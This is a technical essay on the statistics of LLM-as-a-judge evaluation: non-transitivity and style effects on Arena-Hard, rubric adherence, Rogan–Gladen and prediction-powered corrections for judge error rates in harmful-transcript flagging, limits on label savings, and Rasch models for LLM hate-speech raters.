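Because each model is compared only with the baseline, its rating is its win rate on a different scale. The ratings also give untested predictions for pairs of models that the judge never compared. If one model has odds of 6 to 1 against the baseline and another has odds of 2 to 1, the formula gives the first model odds of 3 to 1 against the second.

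Such predictions can be wrong. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that rankings on AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, depended on which model served as the baseline. In four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences as a judge were inconsistent (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A) on 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 21% to 23%.

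Feuer and colleagues say that Elo-style ratings hide such inconsistencies, but the single baseline is the larger problem because it prevents the inconsistencies from appearing in the data. When Xu and colleagues compared every pair of 20 models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

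With the original prompt, the judge gives only an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues replaced it with a prompt under which the judge first gives a verdict on each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Their results therefore apply to a modified version of the benchmark.

Their first diagnostic, schematic adherence, measures how well the five criterion scores (f₁ to f₅) predict the overall score o:

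o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

The β values are weights fitted to the data, and ε is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. R² is the share of the variance in o that the fit explains. A second fit adds the squares and products of the scores, to allow for curves and interactions. The unexplained variance is 1 minus the higher of the two R² values.

| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
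|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, giving reasons | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasons | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, giving reasons | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasons | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

The abstract's figure of more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B is that judge's worst result. The paper's average of about 55% seems to include a 0% for the final leaderboard, which is not a judge. Without that 0%, the average is 61.5%.

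DeepSeek's results may also partly reflect formatting failures. Between 8% and 40% of its scores were unusable, depending on the setup, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini. If the analysis gave the unusable scores a default value, they would look like departures from the rubric.

The evidence covers four judges, all released by early 2025, and doesn't include GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's default judge. The judges mostly evaluated small open-weight models, along with a few larger systems such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, the benchmark now uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Version 2.0 also has new prompts, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the diagnostics on it.

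### Whether the judge was weighting or ignoring its rubric

A judge could combine the criteria sensibly without using a weighted sum. Adding simple curves and interactions raised R² by only 0.02 to 0.04. But the judge is instructed to decide how much each criterion matters for each task, whereas the diagnostic applies the same weights to every task.

Suppose a judge bases its verdicts entirely on correctness for half the prompts and entirely on style for the other half, and that the correctness and style scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The best single set of weights, one half each, explains only 50% of the variance in the verdicts, so the diagnostic would report the other 50% as unexplained even though the judge followed its instructions perfectly. Feuer and colleagues define separate weights for clusters of similar questions, but their adherence score doesn't use them.

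Their finding that most criteria are highly correlated weakens this defence. If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93, the same judge would leave only 3.5% unexplained, because changing the weights on two nearly identical scores makes little difference. Varying weights could therefore explain a figure like DeepSeek's only if the criteria are much less correlated than that in individual verdicts.

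A direct test would be to fit separate weights for each type of task, then use them to predict the judge's verdicts on new prompts. Accurate predictions would show that the judge was adapting its weights to the task, while poor ones would suggest that its verdicts depended on something outside the rubric or were partly random.

### Whether the criteria are separate factors

The second diagnostic, psychometric validity, averages three measures that psychologists use to check questionnaires:

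- **Cronbach's alpha** measures how consistently a criterion ranks the models from one question to the next.
- **The cross-loading ratio** compares how strongly a criterion's scores reflect their own underlying factor with how strongly they reflect any other.
- **The heterotrait-monotrait ratio** compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within one criterion. A value near 1 means the criteria are hard to tell apart.

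Most criteria had correlations above 0.93, which Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 critique of LLM judges, similarly notes that these judges often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

High correlations don't prove that a judge is confusing the criteria, though. A much stronger model will usually write answers that are more correct and more complete, and one set of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. The prompt also makes the criteria overlap somewhat. Its definition of correctness includes following instructions about style, and it states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

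Cronbach's alpha is an even weaker guide to the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises its use in this way because it partly reflects the samples being scored. If all questions vary equally and r is the average correlation between them, then for n questions:

α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 500 questions, an average correlation of just 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.98. Adding very weak models to the comparison would usually raise that correlation, and therefore alpha, even if the judge stayed the same.

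Human raters also let a general impression influence their scores on separate criteria, a tendency called the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 judges that scored student essays, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between criteria after adjusting for essay quality and the rater's strictness. In a comparison with two human raters on two sets of essays, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human. These figures aren't comparable with 0.93, which is a raw correlation and therefore includes real differences in quality.

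A common remedy is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. This could mean that the better models are better on every criterion, or that the judge gives its general impression whatever it is asked.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by editing the answers and recording every criterion score. An edit could insert a factual error without changing the style, or change the style without changing the facts. A factual error should lower only the correctness score. If the style score also falls, the judge is confusing the criteria. If it doesn't, the correlation across models probably reflects real quality. Chen and colleagues apply the same principle when they edit scientific claims.

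In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues ran part of this test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered a model's overall score by 13%, while making the answers sarcastic lowered it by 96%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more weight the judge gives to style than to accuracy, because the sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error affected only one fact. The published losses are for the overall score, so they don't show whether scores on the separate criteria changed as they should.

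### Why the ranking looks so certain

At the leaderboard level, the weighted sum of the criteria had an R² of 0.998, and the fit that added squares and products reached 1.000. The second figure is uninformative because that fit has 21 coefficients and seems to have had only 11 models to predict, and a formula with more coefficients than data points can fit almost any ranking perfectly.

Averaging can explain most of the first figure. Suppose a model's general quality accounts for 10% of the variance in a criterion score and 10% of the variance in the overall verdict, and the rest is unrelated noise. The criterion would explain only 1% of the variance in individual verdicts. If both were averaged over 500 prompts, the criterion would explain about 96% of the variance in verdicts between models. A plain average has this effect too, so the Elo formula doesn't cause it.

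If the verdicts were entirely random, every model would win about half the time. The scores on LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* leaderboard run from 3.0 to 92.0, so the judge must be responding to something consistent about the models, though it may not be what the benchmark is meant to measure.

Length and formatting may affect the scores. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They then added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in answer length, headings, bold text and lists. With this "style control", the request for detail lowered the score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8.

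The same adjustment changes the top of the leaderboard without any new verdicts:

| Model | Score, no style control | Score, style control |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 92.0 (1st) | 79.3 (4th) |
| o1-preview | 90.4 (2nd) | 81.7 (3rd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 85.2 (3rd) | 86.4 (1st) |

The 95% interval for o1-mini's original score runs from 90.8 to 93.0, yet style control moved the score by almost 13 points. Neither score is necessarily right, since a longer answer can be better because it is more thorough. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing verdicts and recalculates the score to show how much it depends on which verdicts happened to be included. The interval doesn't cover uncertainty from the choice of judge, prompt, baseline, verdict weights or style adjustment, and more prompts would narrow it without reducing those uncertainties.

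How clearly a ranking separates models also depends on which models are in it. Li and colleagues report that the intervals didn't overlap for 87.4% of pairs among 20 models, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. Those models ranged from Vicuna-33B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps were large. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studied rubric scores instead of pairwise verdicts, found much less separation among ten current frontier models. On three of its four sets of questions, differences between the models accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores.

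### Putting the uncertainty back into the scores

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a correction with a mathematical guarantee. They measure how far a judge's scores move under irrelevant changes, such as reformatting an answer, and call the typical movement Δ. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The guarantee is that such a change will move the final scores by more than a chosen limit τ with probability at most δ. It requires:

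Δ < τ × √(δ/2)

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be below 0.035. The method also counts departures from the rubric as bias, and sets Δ for these to the square root of the unexplained variance. For GPT-4o-mini, the 2025 figure for unexplained variance is 26.2%, which gives a Δ of 0.51. To bring Δ below 0.035, the scores would have to shrink to less than a fourteenth of their original spread.

Most of the adjustment's effect comes from shrinking the scores. The guarantee allows noise only up to a maximum, which gets smaller as the measured bias grows. Shrinking reduces the effect of a bias in points, but it reduces real differences between models by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, which the paper presents as retained signal. If style counts for more than accuracy in the original ranking, a high correlation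 means that it does in the adjusted ranking too.

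## Correcting a measured rate for the judge's known error rates

Shrinking a judge's scores limits the damage from its bias but doesn't bring the scores closer to the true values. An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can estimate the true rate from the measured one. Medical researchers do this with screening tests, which also miss cases and raise false alarms. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

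### Working back from the measured rate

Suppose a judge flags transcripts in which an AI agent did something harmful. The correction uses four quantities:

- **θ** is the true share of harmful transcripts, which the evaluator wants to know.
- **p** is the share that the judge flags.
- **q₁** is the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful transcripts that it flags.
- **q₀** is its specificity, the share of harmless transcripts that it leaves unflagged.

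Every flagged transcript is either a harmful one that the judge caught or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake, so:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If 10% of transcripts are harmful, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.8, the judge flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 27%. Two thirds of its flags are false alarms. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

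θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.27 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7 = 10%, which is the true rate.

The denominator is Youden's J, the judge's flag rate on harmful transcripts minus its flag rate on harmless ones, which here is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is 0, the judge flags both kinds equally often, so its verdicts give no information about which transcripts are harmful, and the correction would divide by zero.

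J is also the slope of the line relating the measured rate to the true rate. If no transcripts were harmful, this judge would still flag 20% of them, and each percentage point increase in the true rate would raise its flag rate by only 0.7 points. The judge therefore overstates the true rate below two thirds and understates it above that. At two thirds, false positives and missed harmful transcripts cancel out.

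*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for choosing between judges by their J. Raw agreement with humans depends on how common harmful transcripts are, but J doesn't if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order because it equals (J + 1) / 2.

### How precise the corrected rate is

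In practice, an evaluator has to estimate sensitivity from m₁ harmful items and specificity from m₀ harmless ones in a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to account for the uncertainty in these estimates when computing the final interval.

A small error in any input shifts the corrected rate by that error times a slope. The slope is 1/J for the flag rate, (1 − θ)/J for specificity and −θ/J for sensitivity. Squaring each slope, multiplying it by the variance of the corresponding estimate and adding the results gives the approximate variance:

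Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of judged transcripts without human labels. The table applies the formula to the example, with n = 1,000 and m₀ = m₁ = 100.

| Source of uncertainty | Term inside the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.000197 | 13% |
| Specificity | 0.001296 | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 0.000009 | 1% |

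The corrected rate of 10% has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 11 points either side. Judging an unlimited number of transcripts would reduce that margin only from 10.9 points to 10.1, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. The interval around the raw flag rate of 27% extends less than 3 points either side, but it excludes the true value.

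With small calibration sets, the formula can understate the uncertainty. For instance, if a judge labels all 20 harmful items correctly, its estimated sensitivity is 1 and the last term becomes zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set before calculating the interval. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except near the point where the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

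### Which items to label

Equal numbers of harmful and harmless calibration items are wasteful in the example, where specificity causes 86% of the variance and sensitivity 1%. Lee and colleagues, who first posted their paper in November 2025, propose an adaptive way to divide a fixed number of labels:

1. Label a small pilot set, such as 10 items of each kind.
2. Use it to estimate κ = (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁), the ratio of the judge's two error rates.
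3. Choose the remaining items so that m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1)√κ × m₁.

In the example, κ is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and the ratio of harmless to harmful items is about 3.8. With 200 labels, that means labeling 159 harmless items and 41 harmful ones, which narrows the interval from ±10.9 points to ±9.0.

The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are close to 1, which makes the flag rate p close to the true rate θ. When harm is rare and false alarms are common, p is much larger than θ, and the rule assigns too many labels to harmful items. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 185 harmless items and 15 harmful ones, with an interval of ±8.7 points. The approximate rule does only slightly worse here.

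Finding enough harmful transcripts can be a bigger problem. At a true rate of 10%, an evaluator would have to label about 1,000 random transcripts to find 100 harmful ones. Calibration sets with many harmful transcripts therefore usually have to come from another source, such as a different agent. The correction then depends on the judge having the same error rates on the calibration set as on the transcripts being evaluated.

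### Why comparisons are harder

Suppose two models both produce harmful transcripts 10% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.8 on the first model's transcripts but 0.9 on the second's, perhaps because the second model writes more plainly. The judge flags 27% of the first model's transcripts and 18% of the second's, so the second looks safer. As in Rodrigues's travel experiment, the comparison is biased because the judge's error rates differ between the groups being compared.

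Correcting each model's rate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that model's outputs recovers 10% for both. But an evaluator might have labels for the first model only and reuse the judge's error rates from that model for the second. The second model's corrected rate is then (0.18 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or −2.9%, and the apparent gap between the models grows from 9 points to 12.9.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this happens. When both models share one calibration set, the specificity terms cancel from the difference:

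θ̂_B − θ̂_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

The correction only divides the raw difference by J. It can't change which model comes out ahead, and if the judge's errors caused the difference, dividing by a J below 1 makes it larger. The bias in the corrected rate for model A, when the error rates come from model B, is:

bias = [θ_A(q₁,A − q₁,B) − (1 − θ_A)(q₀,A − q₀,B)] / J_B

Separate calibration sets remove this bias but double the labelling, and the result can still be imprecise. In the example, 200 labels for each model would leave an interval of about 13 points either side of the estimated difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately, using 48 labelled items for each. The correction reduced the estimated difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2. The difference was 7.0 according to the study's main reference rater, an LLM,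 so the corrected estimate was only slightly closer to the reference than the raw one.

### Correcting by the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses human labels, but it estimates the judge's average error directly instead of its sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator labels a random sample of the transcripts, measures how far the judge's flag rate exceeds the human rate on that sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled transcripts. In the example, the judge flags 27% of the unlabelled transcripts and overstates the rate by 17 points on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate is 10%.

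A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge receives:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂_cal)

Here Ȳ is the share of the labelled sample that humans call harmful, p̂_cal is the judge's flag rate on the same sample, and p̂ is its flag rate on the unlabelled transcripts. If the judge flags more of the unlabelled transcripts than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained too few harmful transcripts by chance, and the formula raises the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. PPI++ estimates the λ that minimises the estimate's variance.

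*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives variance formulas for these methods. The table applies these formulas to the example, with 200 randomly chosen labelled transcripts and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

| Method | 95% interval, points either side |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.7 |
| Plain PPI | 6.2 |
| Human labels alone | 4.2 |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.27) | 3.8 |

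Two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the judge, and the third is only slightly more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J. They also prove that when verdicts are binary, no standard estimator is more precise than the best version of PPI++.

They tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, using about 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals had total widths of 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points for PPI++. The usual formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human labels alone, would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these results give no evidence that using the judges reduced the number of human labels needed.

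Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, given unlimited judged transcripts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to help at all. If both are 0.9, it helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, whatever the true rate, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

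### Two school subjects and a reversed result

Fiedler tested how these methods perform when the judge's errors differ between models. In the simulations, the true difference between two models was 5 points, and the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity. When the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Separate calibration removed much of the bias but gave wide intervals. PPI++ stayed close to its intended 95% coverage throughout.

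The study then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Each judge saw a model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The study used one third of the questions for calibration. Shared calibration used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

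| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, the raw scores already put the better model 12.7 points behind. The shared correction divided that gap by 0.382, Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers, which widened it to about 33 points. Fiedler describes this as a reversal caused by shared calibration, but the correction only enlarged an existing error. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correction also widened the gap, from 11.5 to 21.8 points.

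In biology, PPI++ got the sign of the difference right, but its interval missed the true value. An uneven split of the questions seems to be a more direct cause than poor judge quality, which is how Fiedler explains such failures. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that Gemma answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. A good judge would have helped to detect this difference between the calibration and test sets, but Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so its verdicts on the test questions could do little to correct for the uneven split.

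### What J and its differences reveal

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals. A low J is a sign that corrected rates will be unstable, and a clear difference in J is a reason not to use one calibration set for both models. Both occurred in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 when judging Gemma and 0.38 when judging Qwen, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

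In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero. But shared calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about two models of almost equal accuracy. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warnings, not as proof that a comparison is safe.

The difference in J can also fail to reveal bias, and more labels would not fix this. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on one model, and a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 on the other. J is 0.7 for both, so the difference is zero, but Fiedler's bias formula gives an error of 14 points when the models share a calibration set.

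On the study's engineering questions, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J between Gemma and Qwen also included zero. But its specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Shared calibration put Gemma 20.8 points ahead, when the true lead was 1.2 points. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

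### At most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels a judge could save under the best possible correction. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They prove that, with any unbiased method, a set of labels can be worth at most this many times its actual size:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This holds no matter how many transcripts the judge assesses. In the harmful-transcript example, ρ² is 0.22 and the limit is 1.29, so 200 labels could be worth at most about 258.

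Their main theorem concerns models at least as good as the judge. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and let a be the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the limit is at most 2, so the judge can save at most half the labels.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge is also right about 90 of them. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers and makes its 10 mistakes by rejecting correct ones, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels, ρ², is then 0.44, and each label used with the judge is worth at most 1.8 labels used without it. If the judge instead accepted all 100 answers, it would still be right about 90 of them, but its verdicts would save no labels.

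The proof assumes binary verdicts, labelled items drawn uniformly at random from the model's own outputs, and a method that uses only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the answers. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI++ when judges give probabilities. The comparison between a and b is natural when the judge has to answer the same questions as the model, but less so when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be right more often than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

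For safety measurements, however, the condition depends more on how rare failures are than on which model is more capable. If an agent behaves safely in 99% of transcripts, the theorem applies to any judge that is wrong about at least 1% of them, even if the judge is far more capable than the agent. Judges are therefore least able to reduce the number of labels needed when failures are rare, which is also when finding failures by hand takes the most work.

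On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the estimated limit exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for every model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of binary verdicts raised the savings factor on MMLU, but not above 2 when the evaluated model was better than the judge. When the items were divided into groups before sampling, using a judge also rarely saved more than half the labels compared with the same sampling scheme without one.

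### When the error rates do not carry over

An evaluator can avoid the factor-of-two limit by reusing sensitivity and specificity measured on an earlier model, because the new model's transcripts then don't need labels. PPI's correction can't be reused this way, because the judge's average error depends on how common harmful transcripts are. Suppose half the transcripts in a calibration set are harmful and the judge flags 55% of the set, for an average error of 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from the measured 27% gives 22% instead of the true 10%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 10%.

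Lee and colleagues present this as the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen. The method requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, which they consider realistic when the judge and prompt stay the same. But even a judge that treats every transcript consistently can have different error rates on different agents if one agent produces more transcripts that are hard to judge.

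*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the change in sensitivity:

new sensitivity − old sensitivity = Cov(w(X), s(X))

X describes the transcript, s(X) is the judge's sensitivity on transcripts of that kind, and w(X) is how much more common that kind is among the new agent's harmful transcripts than among those in the calibration set. The covariance is taken over the harmful calibration transcripts, and a matching formula for specificity uses the harmless ones. The error rate changes only if the mix shifts towards kinds of transcript that the judge classifies more or less accurately.

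Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.95 on short transcripts and 0.65 on long ones. Half of the harmless calibration transcripts, all from an old agent, are long, so average specificity is 0.80. If 80% of a new agent's harmless transcripts are long, average specificity falls to 0.71. With a true rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.9, the judge flags 35.1% of the new agent's transcripts, and correcting that figure with the old specificity gives 21.6%. More calibration labels from the old agent would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate but not its bias.

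A judge's error rates can plausibly shift between the calibration set and the data being corrected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges' accuracy fell close to chance as the evaluated model, the type of attack and the topic changed, although its human labels cover only responses that another judge had already flagged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, but the calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The researchers applied the same error rates to those pairs and acknowledge that this assumption is untested.

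One remedy is to correct short and long transcripts separately and combine the results. This works only if the evaluator knows which features affect the judge's error rates and has enough labels for each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and allows these rates to vary between groups.

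The flag rate alone doesn't show whether the judge's specificity has changed. A rate of 35.1% could mean that 21.6% of transcripts are harmful and specificity is still 0.80, or that 10% are harmful and specificity has fallen to 0.71. Only new labels can distinguish these cases. Labeling about 110 random transcripts from the new agent would yield roughly 100 harmless ones, enough to estimate specificity to within about 9 percentage points. The same labels would be enough to estimate the harmful share to within about 6 points without any judge.

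## Separating judge severity from quality with Rasch models

Sensitivity and specificity suit yes/no verdicts, but many judges give ratings on a scale. If one judge gives a summary 3 out of 5 and another gives a different summary 4, the second summary may be better, or the second judge may be more lenient. Exam boards have the same problem with human examiners. One solution is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch devised for test results. It estimates quality and severity (how strict a judge is) together from many overlapping ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used it to study LLMs that rated online comments for hatefulness.

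### Four terms for each rating

The many-facet Rasch model describes the choice between two adjacent ratings, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(P(higher rating) / P(lower rating)) = θ − δ − α − τ

- **θ** is the quality of the text, or whatever other property the scale measures.
- **δ** is the difficulty of the criterion, since a high rating may be harder to earn for originality than for grammar.
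- **α** is the judge's severity.
- **τ** is the threshold for moving from the lower rating to the higher one.

The left side is the log-odds of the higher rating, and all four terms are in the same unit, the logit. If quality is 1 and the other terms are 0, the log-odds are 1 and the probability of the higher rating is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Raising severity from 0 to 1 lowers the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 0.50. The text would need a quality of 2 to get the higher rating from this stricter judge 73% of the time. On a scale with more than two ratings, these probabilities apply when the judge chooses one of the two adjacent ratings.

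The judges must rate some of the same texts. If a strict judge rated only one system's answers and a lenient judge rated only another's, no calculation could show whether a difference in scores came from the judges or the systems. If every judge rates every text on every criterion, sorting the texts by θ gives the same order as sorting them by total score, because all the texts face the same mix of strict and lenient judges. The correction therefore changes the ranking only when different texts have different judges.

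### Why misfit counts against the measurement

The main attraction of the Rasch model is invariance, which means that a comparison between two texts doesn't depend on which judge rated them. If the same judge rates texts A and B on the same criterion, the difference in log-odds is:

(θ_A − δ − α − τ) − (θ_B − δ − α − τ) = θ_A − θ_B

Suppose text A has a quality of 1, text B has a quality of 0, and judges answer yes or no. A judge with a severity of 0 approves A 73% of the time and B 50% of the time. A judge with a severity of 2 approves them 27% and 12% of the time. But when a judge approves exactly one of the texts, it is A 73% of the time for both judges, provided the verdicts are independent. An evaluator can therefore estimate the difference in quality without knowing the judge's severity.

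Rasch practitioners avoid the common practice of adding parameters to a statistical model that fits badly, because the extra parameters can destroy invariance. Suppose one judge is strict only about informal writing. Adding a term for that judge and style would improve the fit, but the gap between a formal text and an informal one would then depend on who judged them. Practitioners instead take the misfit as a sign that a criterion is ambiguous, a judge is erratic or the construct is not a single quantity, and they revise the questions or the scale. But an evaluator who removes every question that fits badly may end up with a consistent scale that no longer covers the construct.

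### A hate-speech scale built for people

Sachdeva and Boudol used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, covering topics from sentiment and respectfulness to insult, dehumanisation, and calls for violence and genocide. The corpus's creators built the scale with Rasch methods. For instance, they merged the five answers to the genocide question into two because raters did not use the five in an orderly way.

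Nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. Thirty-three LLMs, including these nine, rated 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. The researchers fitted the Rasch model in two ways. One fit used the LLMs' ratings alone. The other fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, and estimated only the LLMs' severities and thresholds.

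The rated texts were comments written by people. The same equation applies to rating the outputs of other models, but the size of the effects may differ.

"Severity" can be confusing here because θ measures hatefulness. A severe rater is less likely to give high hatefulness ratings, so it flags fewer comments.

All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B had −1.27. On a question where GPT-5.4 is equally likely to choose either of two adjacent answers, Llama would choose the more hateful one about 75% of the time. Across the larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52). Eight of the 33 are versions of Claude and seven come from OpenAI, so the evidence for this trend is weaker than it would be with 33 unrelated models.

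The scale based on LLM ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but comments that range from supportive to genocidal are fairly easy to rank. The two scales differed at the hateful end. LLMs were less likely than people to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide, but more likely to call it hate speech.

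One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of human raters called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine LLMs did. Another comment was about violence against disabled people, and 75% of human raters called it genocidal, but only one LLM did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs read the most serious questions literally but apply the general label to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group, perhaps because of safety training. A single agreement rate would have combined these opposite tendencies.

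### When the scale changes with the prompt or the target

The researchers also reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first. The four LLMs with the lowest capability scores, out of nine, then flagged significantly less. The largest change was for GPT-OSS-120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by a factor of 1.84. That would lower a probability of 50% to 35%, so Sachdeva and Boudol's description of the model as roughly half as likely to raise its rating is accurate only for the odds.

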